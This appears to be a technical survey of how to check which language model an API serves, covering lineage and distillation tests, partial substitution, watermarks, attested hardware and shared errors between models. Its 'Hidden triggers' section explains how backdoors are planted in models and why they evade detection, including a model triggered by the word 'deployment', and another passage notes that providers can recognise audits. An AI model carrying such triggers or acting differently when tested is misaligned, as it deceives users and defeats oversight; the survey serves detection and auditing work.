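The tester needs the candidate's log-probabilities to select the questions, but needs only text from the suspect. The questions come from a public exam, so a company that expected the test could train its model to answer them differently. A 1% false alarm rate is also too high for a broad search, because a developer who screened all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would flag about 29,000 unrelated ones. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

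### Token counts and the Composer case

Many services report the number of tokens in a prompt for billing. Models that share a tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, should give matching counts, apart from a fixed number of extra tokens for hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether these easily obtained counts can be used to identify a model's family.

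Chen's score is the share of texts for which the difference between the billed token count and the tokenizer's count equals the most common difference. For example, the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick billed 5, 3 and 3 more tokens for its three test messages than Maverick's tokenizer gives, so the score is 2/3. If the endpoint had added the same number of tokens to every message, the score would have been 1.

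Chen compared 24 pairs of endpoints using 30 texts, repeated each comparison three times, and used half of the pairs to set the threshold. Among these 12, the six pairs from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1, and the six from different families scored between 0.27 and 0.53. A threshold of 0.725 separated the two groups.

Chen then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 12 pairs. Six could not be scored because services limited or refused requests or left out the token counts. Among the remaining six, the test separated both cross-family pairs but recognized only two of the four same-family pairs. It missed the pairing of Qwen 3.8 Flash with Qwen 3.8 27B and that of dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro. With four same-family pairs, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 15% to 85%. The family labels come from public names, so even a perfect result would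 not have shown that one model's weights were derived from another's. Matching token counts are good evidence of the same tokenizer and request format, but two models can share these without one being built from the other.

A shared tokenizer can still be a useful lead. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's, according to besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, a less established source than the news reports. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's weights, according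 to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

The company's admission settled the case, and none of the reports mentions a statistical test. A similarity test would have had difficulty with this case because the fine-tuned models in the benchmarks had usually changed much less. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot could in principle have run the training-order test, since it knows the order of its own data.

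### Which model came first

A similarity test cannot show which of two models is the parent, because agreement between them is symmetric. The training-order test can identify the parent because the developer shuffles the child's training data after the parent has finished training, so the parent's behavior should not correlate with the order of that data.

Ogawa and colleagues use log-probabilities to infer which model was built from which. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and models built from the fine-tuned model keep part of the increase. Suppose model A does better than the base model on medical questions only, while model B does better on both medical and legal questions. Someone probably trained the base model on medicine to make A, then trained A on law to make B. The method uses this evidence to score every possible parent for every model,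 then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

On 25 artificial family trees, most with seven models, the method found the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing. It used the original training examples. The tester also has to know which tasks the developers trained on and obtain log-probabilities for texts the tester chooses, which few commercial endpoints provide. A tester with both models' weights can use more direct methods, such as those of Li and colleagues, to establish whether one model was built from the other and which is the parent.

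### Detecting distillation

Distillation brings a student's answers closer to its teacher's without making them the same. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that, for students based on Qwen and Llama models, classifiers could still separate the student's answers from the teacher's after distillation, though less well than before. An equality test with enough samples would therefore reject equality even for a student and its teacher, so a rejection doesn't show whether one model learned from the other.

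Chen and Du propose a test with a p-value. The auditor trains two groups of small models from the same base. One group learns from the teacher's written reasoning on a set of questions, and the other learns only from standard reference answers to those questions. The auditor then measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning, token by token, and does the same for the suspect. The measurements are summed over all the questions into a single score that is high when the suspect resembles the distilled group. With *M* models in the independent group, the p-value is

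$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of independent models that score at least as high as the suspect}}{M+1}$$

The experiment used Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher, copies of Llama 3.2 3B as the students, 50 models in each group, and 500 questions. The test detected every distilled suspect and raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.02, just above the smallest p-value that 50 models allow (1/51). It needed to combine results across questions because a single question separated the two groups only slightly better than chance. Students that learned from a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning scored lower, but a version of the test with 20 models per group still detected them at the 0.05 level.

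Chen and Du name three limits. Training the comparison models could be expensive for the largest systems. The auditor must know some of the questions the suspect trained on, which a provider might find in its logs. The suspect must also have gone through the same training procedure as the comparison models. A further weakness is that the independent group learned only from reference answers. A student of another teacher would also have learned to write out its reasoning, so the test might misclassify it as a student of this one.

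Other methods work from text alone. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains one stand-in model to imitate the suspected teacher and another to imitate the suspect, then compares which internal components the two stand-ins use. The method classified every case correctly, but it was tested on only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and one type of student. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detector for teachers whose providers watermarked their text. Students pick up traces of the watermark, which the detector looks for in their text. Further training on ordinary text weakens these traces, so a developer could use it to make the distillation harder to detect.

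## What text-only tests miss

Most of the methods described so far can work from sampled text alone. However, some differences between two models are unlikely to appear in any sample a customer could afford, and others never appear in the text.

### Untested prompts and rare behavior

An equality test covers only the prompts in the tester's set. Ten thousand answers to 25 prompts give no direct evidence about any other prompt. Models can differ much more on some prompts than on others, as the MMD test's results for French and English prompts showed.

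A tester can support a broader conclusion by drawing prompts at random from customers' real requests. A sample with no examples of some behavior then limits how common that behavior can be. If it occurs in a share *p* of answers, the probability that *N* independent answers contain no example is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

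If a behavior never appears in n independent answers, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 3/n of all answers, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 250 answers without the behavior, it could still occur in up to 1.2% of answers. To show that it occurs less than once in a million answers, the tester needs about three million answers without it and an automatic check that recognizes it. Collecting that many answers takes more than eight hours at 100 requests a second. A service that answers 100 million requests a day would produce a one-in-a-million behavior about 100 times a day.

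Text-only tests can also miss rare differences between models. Suppose one model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of 1,000 answers and another never does. A sample of 250 answers from the first model contains no such advice 78% of the time, so the two samples usually look equally safe. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>, because the observed rate is almost always zero for both. The paper studies estimates that use the model's logits, which customers of a text-only service cannot see.

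The 3/*N* bound applies to the average rate over requests like those sampled. A behavior that appears once in a million ordinary requests may appear every time for someone who knows which prompt triggers it.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and the bank would not discover it by checking the model's accuracy on past applications.

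Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are impossible to find by querying the model. Their construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but it is practically impossible to forge one without the secret key. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original model answers.

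A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two models differ. An equality test therefore has no power against this backdoor, regardless of its kernel or sample size, because every answer the tester collects comes from the original model's computation.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also assumes that the tester has only a feasible amount of computing power, since someone with unlimited power could try every possible signature. It covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but the reasoning also applies to a text service whose provider controls both the model and the software around it.

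Someone who can read the model's code can see the signature check in this construction. A second theorem shows that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that even testers who have the weights cannot detect, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. This result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random, whereas developers of language models train all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

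Most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, in which an attacker pairs inputs containing the trigger with the desired response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that these backdoors cannot have the same kind of protection if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training that installs the rule this way also learns it, so a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from those examples, the attacker's training can't install it either.

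Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacked models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, both groups of models had about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

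These results help a developer who inspects a model before release, but the customer of a text-only service has neither the weights nor examples of the trigger. The proof also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that writes such backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Even with access to a model's weights, detection misses some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 21%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that uses a model's internal activations on a Llama 2 model that repeats a hostile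 phrase when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so someone who sent them to the model and read only the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Let *P* be the output distribution of the genuine model, *R* that of the cheaper one, and *q* the share of requests that go to the cheaper one. The endpoint's output distribution is then (1 − *q*)*P* + *qR*. Its average list of kernel features lies only a fraction *q* of the way from *P*'s average to *R*'s. Since the MMD is a squared distance, it shrinks by *q*²:

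$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-q)P+qR\big)=q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

In the earlier example, where endpoint A returns 37 in 40% of its answers and B returns 73 instead, the one-hot MMD is 0.32. An endpoint that sends a tenth of its requests to B and the rest to A returns 37 in 36% of its answers and 73 in 4%. Its MMD from A is 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032, a hundredth of the MMD between A and B.

The random error in an estimated MMD between equal distributions shrinks as 1/*N*, so the number of samples needed grows as 1/*q*². The table assumes that 250 answers are enough to detect a complete substitution. Its last column gives the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of including at least one from the other model.

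| Share from the other model | Answers needed by the MMD test | Answers for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 1 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 20% | 6,250 | 14 |
| 10% | 25,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 | 299 |

Cai and colleagues found this loss of power when they simulated a provider that sent a fifth of its requests to an 8-bit copy. They also examined text classifiers, questions about the model's identity, benchmark scores and log-probabilities. An 8-bit copy's output has nearly the same style as the original's, and the copy identifies itself by the same name, so classifiers and identity questions do little to detect it. Benchmarks average over many questions, which hides partial substitution. If the substitute scores 20 points lower and answers a tenth of the questions, the endpoint's score falls by only 2 points. Log-probabilities are stronger evidence but often unavailable,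 so Cai and colleagues suggest trusted hardware where text is not enough.

### Counting the answers that do not fit

The last column of the table grows much more slowly than the MMD column, so a test that can recognize individual answers from the other model needs far fewer samples. In the example, A never returns 73, while 4% of the endpoint's answers are 73. A tester who looks for 73 has a 95% chance of seeing it within 74 answers.

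*API-TAIL* applies this idea to ordinary prompts. The tester needs the weights of the claimed model and one answer to each prompt. The score depends on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a token. Let *s* be the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H* the average surprisal that the claimed model would produce there, and σ² its variance. The score of an answer is

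$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 0.5 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 15 and the standard deviation is 5.5. If the actual total is 33, the score is (33 − 15) / 5.5 = 3.3. The test counts the answer as atypical because its score is above 3.

Changes that an honest provider might make, such as using a different temperature, shift the scores of all answers together. The tester therefore chooses the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero before counting the atypical answers. To set the threshold for the count, the tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations that honest providers might use. For one model and type of prompt, the test flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of its 200 answers were atypical.

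On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that sold Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The researchers simulated these providers by mixing answers from the substitutes' real endpoints with answers from their own copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Up to 30 tokens | Up to 400 tokens |
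|---|---|---|
| Previous release, independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same family | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |

The previous release is the hardest substitute to detect, and the detection rate varies with who serves it. When the developer's own platform served it and the answers were long, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of 400 requests were substituted. The test can also wrongly flag an honest provider whose settings lie outside the chosen configurations. One endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

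IRIS, the random-string method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin, estimates the share of substituted answers without using the claimed model's weights. It needs samples from a trusted endpoint for that model and from each likely substitute. Its classifier scores how unlike the claimed model each string is. The tester sets a cutoff and calls an answer above it a tell. Both models produce some tells, so the tester first measures the rate for each. If *f* is the share of tells among the suspect endpoint's answers, α the genuine model's rate and *r* the substitute's rate, the estimated share of substituted answers is

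$$\hat q=\frac{f-\alpha}{r-\alpha}$$

Suppose the genuine model produces a tell in 2% of its answers and the substitute in 60%. The tester flags an endpoint if at least 8 of 200 answers contain a tell, which happens just under 5% of the time when the endpoint serves only the genuine model. If the endpoint sends a tenth of its requests to the substitute, 7.8% of its answers contain tells on average, and the test flags it 99% of the time. If 16 of the 200 answers contain tells, the estimated share sent to the substitute is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 10%. If the substitute is not in the catalogue, its tell rate is unknown, but assuming the maximum of 100% gives a lower bound of about 6% on the estimated share.

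IRIS sets the number of requests before the tester contacts the suspect endpoint. As long as the substitute's tells outnumber those that occur by chance, the required number grows roughly as 1/*q* instead of 1/*q*², where *q* is the substitute's share of requests. IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. For substitutes in the catalogue, it estimated the share to within 4 percentage points. These results cover only pairs of models whose random strings differ enough to produce usable tells.

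### Providers that expect a test

These calculations assume that the endpoint treats the tester's requests like everyone else's. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider may recognize an audit and respond to it differently. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 study that found a weaker model can imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. A larger sample does not help in either case, because the answers no longer represent what customers receive. Testers can reduce the risk by using varied, private prompts that resemble ordinary requests, but no text-only test can rule out special treatment.

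### Hidden reasoning

Many services hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps and show only a summary or the final answer. Two endpoints can then return the same short answers after very different amounts of reasoning. A tester who uses only easy questions would find no difference, although the endpoints might answer hard ones differently.

A summary is weak evidence of which model wrote the answer because the service may produce the summary separately. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark for summaries. Before the service opens, an auditor assigns each model a secret list of tokens covering about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. To check whether a published summary fits the claimed model, the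 auditor counts the listed tokens in the summary.

On four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the test caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on math questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Heavy rewriting of the summaries lowered the average on math to 79%. In the worst case, 63% of deliberate imitations passed as genuine. The provider must run the add-on. A genuine watermark verifies only the summary, so another model could still have written the final answer.

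### Log-probabilities and shared random seeds

Log-probabilities help most when only some replies come from another model. If a tenth do, 29 replies to the same prompt will probably include at least one from that model. Its log-probabilities would usually stand out from the small rounding differences among the other replies, if the tester checks each reply before averaging. Log-probabilities also show the chance of some unlikely next tokens, although a list of the top 5 to 20 omits the rarest ones. The extra cost is small, but the tester depends on the provider to return them.

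Shared random seeds allow a much stricter check. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random numbers a program will use. Many programs that run language models choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. With logit ℓ, temperature *T* and noise *g* for each token *i*, the chosen token is

$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T\,g_i)$$

A tester who has the seed, the weights and the sampling software can recompute the noise and work out which token the provider should have returned. Suppose the temperature is 1 and "Paris" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while "Lyon" has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.7. The totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so the correct output is "Lyon". If the provider returns "Paris", the gap is 0.1, which rounding differences could explain much more easily than a gap of 3. The test in *DiFR* averages these gaps over many tokens.

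In one study's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the tester. The test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Qwen3-30B-A3B varied more than the other models across types of graphics processor. When the researchers accepted several processor setups as honest, the standard test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

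The tester needs little computation, since checking a finished text takes one pass through the model, while the rank-based test requires generating many reference answers. The provider does no extra computation but must accept a seed from the customer and disclose its sampling procedure. At temperature 0 the tester needs no seed, but this checks only the temperature-0 requests. Both the seeded and temperature-0 versions require the model's weights, so customers cannot use them on closed models, but a developer could use them to check its own servers.

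*DiFR* also tests fingerprints of the model's internal activations. The provider sends a few extra numbers with some of the tokens, and the tester compares them with numbers computed from a trusted copy of the model. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. These fingerprints show that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote the text, since a provider could run text from any source through the model.

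### Comparing the weights

Someone with the weights of two models can test, without sampling any text, whether one descends from the other. The null hypothesis in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is that the two models started training from independent random weights. The test uses two facts about the hidden units in a network layer. Renumbering them, along with their connections, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and random starting weights make every numbering equally likely.

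If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 57 in one will still be similar to unit 57 in the other, whereas in independent models it is no more likely to resemble that unit than any other. The tester pairs the units one-to-one by similarity, then measures the rank correlation between the paired units' index numbers. In a layer of 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million.

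The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. These included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model built by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

This version requires both models to have the same architecture, and a developer can defeat it by deliberately altering the weights. A second version first aligns the two models' internal activations, so it is harder to evade and works across different architectures. It traced the layers of Llama 3.2 3B to those of Llama 3.1 8B. Its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but they behaved like valid ones on 141 unrelated pairs.

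The null hypothesis of the weight-comparison test concerns only the starting weights, so two models trained separately on the same data count as independent, and so do a distilled model and its teacher. Such models could still behave very similarly. The test also requires full access to both models. The training-order test can work through an endpoint, but it requires the candidate parent's training records.

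### Attested hardware

Having a model's weights does not show that an endpoint is using them. Attested hardware addresses this by having the provider run the model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement about the software and data loaded there. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes a hash of the weights at startup, a short code that changes if any part of the weights changes. The hardware signs this code together with a fresh number, so an old statement cannot pass for a new one. One signed statement can cover a whole batch of requests, which reduces the overhead for each customer.

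Attestation can work for closed models because the customer doesn't need the weights. The developer only has to publish the correct hash. If attestation shows that two services run the same weights with the same software and system prompt, there is no need to sample their outputs, and the match also holds for untested prompts, including any that contain hidden triggers. The shared weights could still contain a backdoor.

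*PAL\*M* (2026) measured the overhead on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. It was 43% to 64% for a single prompt and 4% to 11% for a session.

The provider has to install suitable hardware and let customers check the signed statements. Customers have to trust the processor's manufacturer, the processor's built-in software and the service that verifies the statements, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would avoid relying on the hardware, but they are far too slow. One system that *DiFR* cites takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, or about three days for a 100-token answer.

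Customers also need to check what an attestation statement covers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) uses attestation for the gateway that passes customers' requests to a provider. This protects the route to the provider but does not identify the model the provider runs. Verifying the statement and opening an encrypted session each took less than 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, while a typical answer took more than 3 seconds.

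A hash mismatch also doesn't show how differently two models behave. An 8-bit copy of a model has a completely different hash from the original, just as an unrelated model does.

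## Whether models that write differently make the same mistakes

A failed equality test or mismatched hashes show that two models differ, but not how often both fail on the same case. A hospital that uses one model to draft summaries and another to check them needs to know that rate.

### How often two models fail together

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model answers prompt *x* wrongly. If two identical copies answer separately, both are wrong on that prompt with probability *p*(*x*)². Over all prompts, the rate at which both fail is

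$$\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[p(x)]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(p(x)\big)$$

The first term is the rate for two independent models with the same accuracy. The second is the variance of *p*(*x*), which is large when errors cluster on particular prompts. The table shows three models that are each wrong 10% of the time overall.

| How the model fails | Two copies both wrong |
|---|---|
| Always on 10% of prompts, never on the rest | 10% |
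| Half the time on 20% of prompts, never on the rest | 5% |
| 10% of the time on every prompt | 1% |

The two copies have the same output distribution in every row, so an equality test correctly finds no difference. But the second copy is useless as a check in the first row and as good as an independent model in the last.

The calculation comes from software engineering, where companies sometimes have separate teams write the same program so that one version may still work when another fails. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a model in which programs written by teams that never communicate still fail together, because all the teams find the same inputs difficult. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two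 such programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

For two different models, with error probabilities *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*), the rate at which both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_1(x)\,p_2(x)]=\mathbb{E}[p_1(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_2(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big)$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. It does not depend on how the models phrase their answers. If two models always give the same answer, but one writes "Lyon." where the other writes "The answer is Lyon.", their replies never match and the total variation distance is 1, even though they make all the same errors.

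In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a program in Python, Rust or Pascal that decides from radar data whether to authorize the launch of a missile interceptor. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a first check. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had made the same mistake in geometry, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

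Having three programs vote still reduced failures. Of the possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, although one bad version caused more than half of the single programs' failures.

### A measure of shared mistakes

To measure shared mistakes, a tester has to give both models the same questions, mark the answers, and compare the models' agreement with the level expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. Raw agreement is misleading because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. Churn is also unsuitable because it leaves out shared errors.

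Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define a chance-adjusted measure for multiple-choice questions. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Here *p*₁(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the first model gives to option *o* on question *x*. A tester who sees only text uses 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. If the models' average probabilities for the correct option are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, the agreement expected by chance is

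$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected of independent models.

Suppose two models each get 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right. They are both right on 720 and both wrong on 120, and on 90 of those 120 they choose the same wrong option. The observed agreement is 0.81, the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and κ is 0.45. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 13 of them.

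Two copies of a model that always gives the same answers have a κ of 1, while two copies of a model that errs at random, with the same probabilities on every question, have a κ of 0. κ therefore separates the first and last rows of the table, where an equality test finds no difference between the models.

If the models in the example never chose the same wrong option, κ would fall to 0.19, although both would still be wrong on 120 questions. The number that matters depends on how the customer uses the second model. A hospital that sends every disagreement to a doctor would then catch all 120 errors, instead of missing 90 as in the original example. If nobody compares the answers, the rate at which both models are wrong matters most.

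### What large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

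Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers. Choosing the two most accurate models available may therefore be a poor way to get independent errors.

Models from the same provider tend to make more of the same mistakes, but the difference is usually small. The first two rows of the table are regression estimates for model pairs of average accuracy. The last two come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which compared 15 models from nine providers.

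| Study and questions | Measure | Different providers | Same provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer | 40% | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer | 60% | 62% |
| Chen, mixed subjects | Correlation of errors | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | Correlation of errors | 0.38 | 0.40 |

On the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture added another 8 percentage points. A shared base model can have a much larger effect. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

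Other studies found no effect of family. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen, whose errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The study had only six configurations, but it suggests that overlap in errors is a better guide than family to how much a second stage helps. Replacing one model's verdicts with those of a second stage gained 10 points where the overlap was smallest and 3 points where it was largest.

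Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, also found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike. They asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities such as those in physics puzzles, about 350 times per question, and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when the answers came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Nearly all of the correlation came from the average error on each question, which corresponds to the variance term in the calculation above. The random variation between answers to the same question was practically uncorrelated.

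By the study's formula, thirty answers from one model carry as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models carry as much as 1.65. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with asking each model repeatedly, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

Shared mistakes also limit majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

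Pairwise measures can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could then be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen found that all 67 models in a pool failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Neither a vote among these models nor a system that picks one model's answer could solve those 17 problems.

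### Shared blind spots or hard questions

The main objection to these results is that some questions are harder than others. Two models with nothing in common would still fail together on the hard ones, and a baseline that uses only their overall accuracies would count this as excess agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that also estimates the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues.

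But the difficulty estimates come from the same models. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, because any question that all of these models failed looked hard. The excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face data, some of the remaining structure followed developers and model families rather than subjects, which they take as evidence of real shared tendencies. They could not settle this for the Helm data, and they prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

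When both models miss the same diagnosis, the patient is just as badly off whatever the cause. The cause matters when the hospital decides how to catch such errors. If the cases are hard for everyone, a human checker would miss them too, but if they are hard mainly for language models, a human would help more than a third model.

Forecasting offers some evidence that different models make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

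### Distribution distance as a first screen

Grading answers takes questions with known answers, while a distance between output distributions needs only samples. There is a sound mathematical argument for starting with the distance. Compared with the average result of asking either model twice, pairing two different models lowers the rate at which both fail by exactly

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1(x)-p_2(x))^2\big]$$

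On any prompt, two models' error probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their output distributions. If that distance is at most 0.1 on every prompt, a second model lowers the rate of joint failure by at most half a percentage point. A small distance is good evidence that a second model adds little, and it would reveal a reseller's relabelled copy without grading any answers.

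This screen works best for short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For long texts, even identical weights on two serving programs were 0.586 apart, which allows a reduction of up to 17 points and so rules out nothing. The screen should also use the size of the distance rather than a p-value, because an equality test can reject a lightly fine-tuned copy that still makes most of the original's mistakes.

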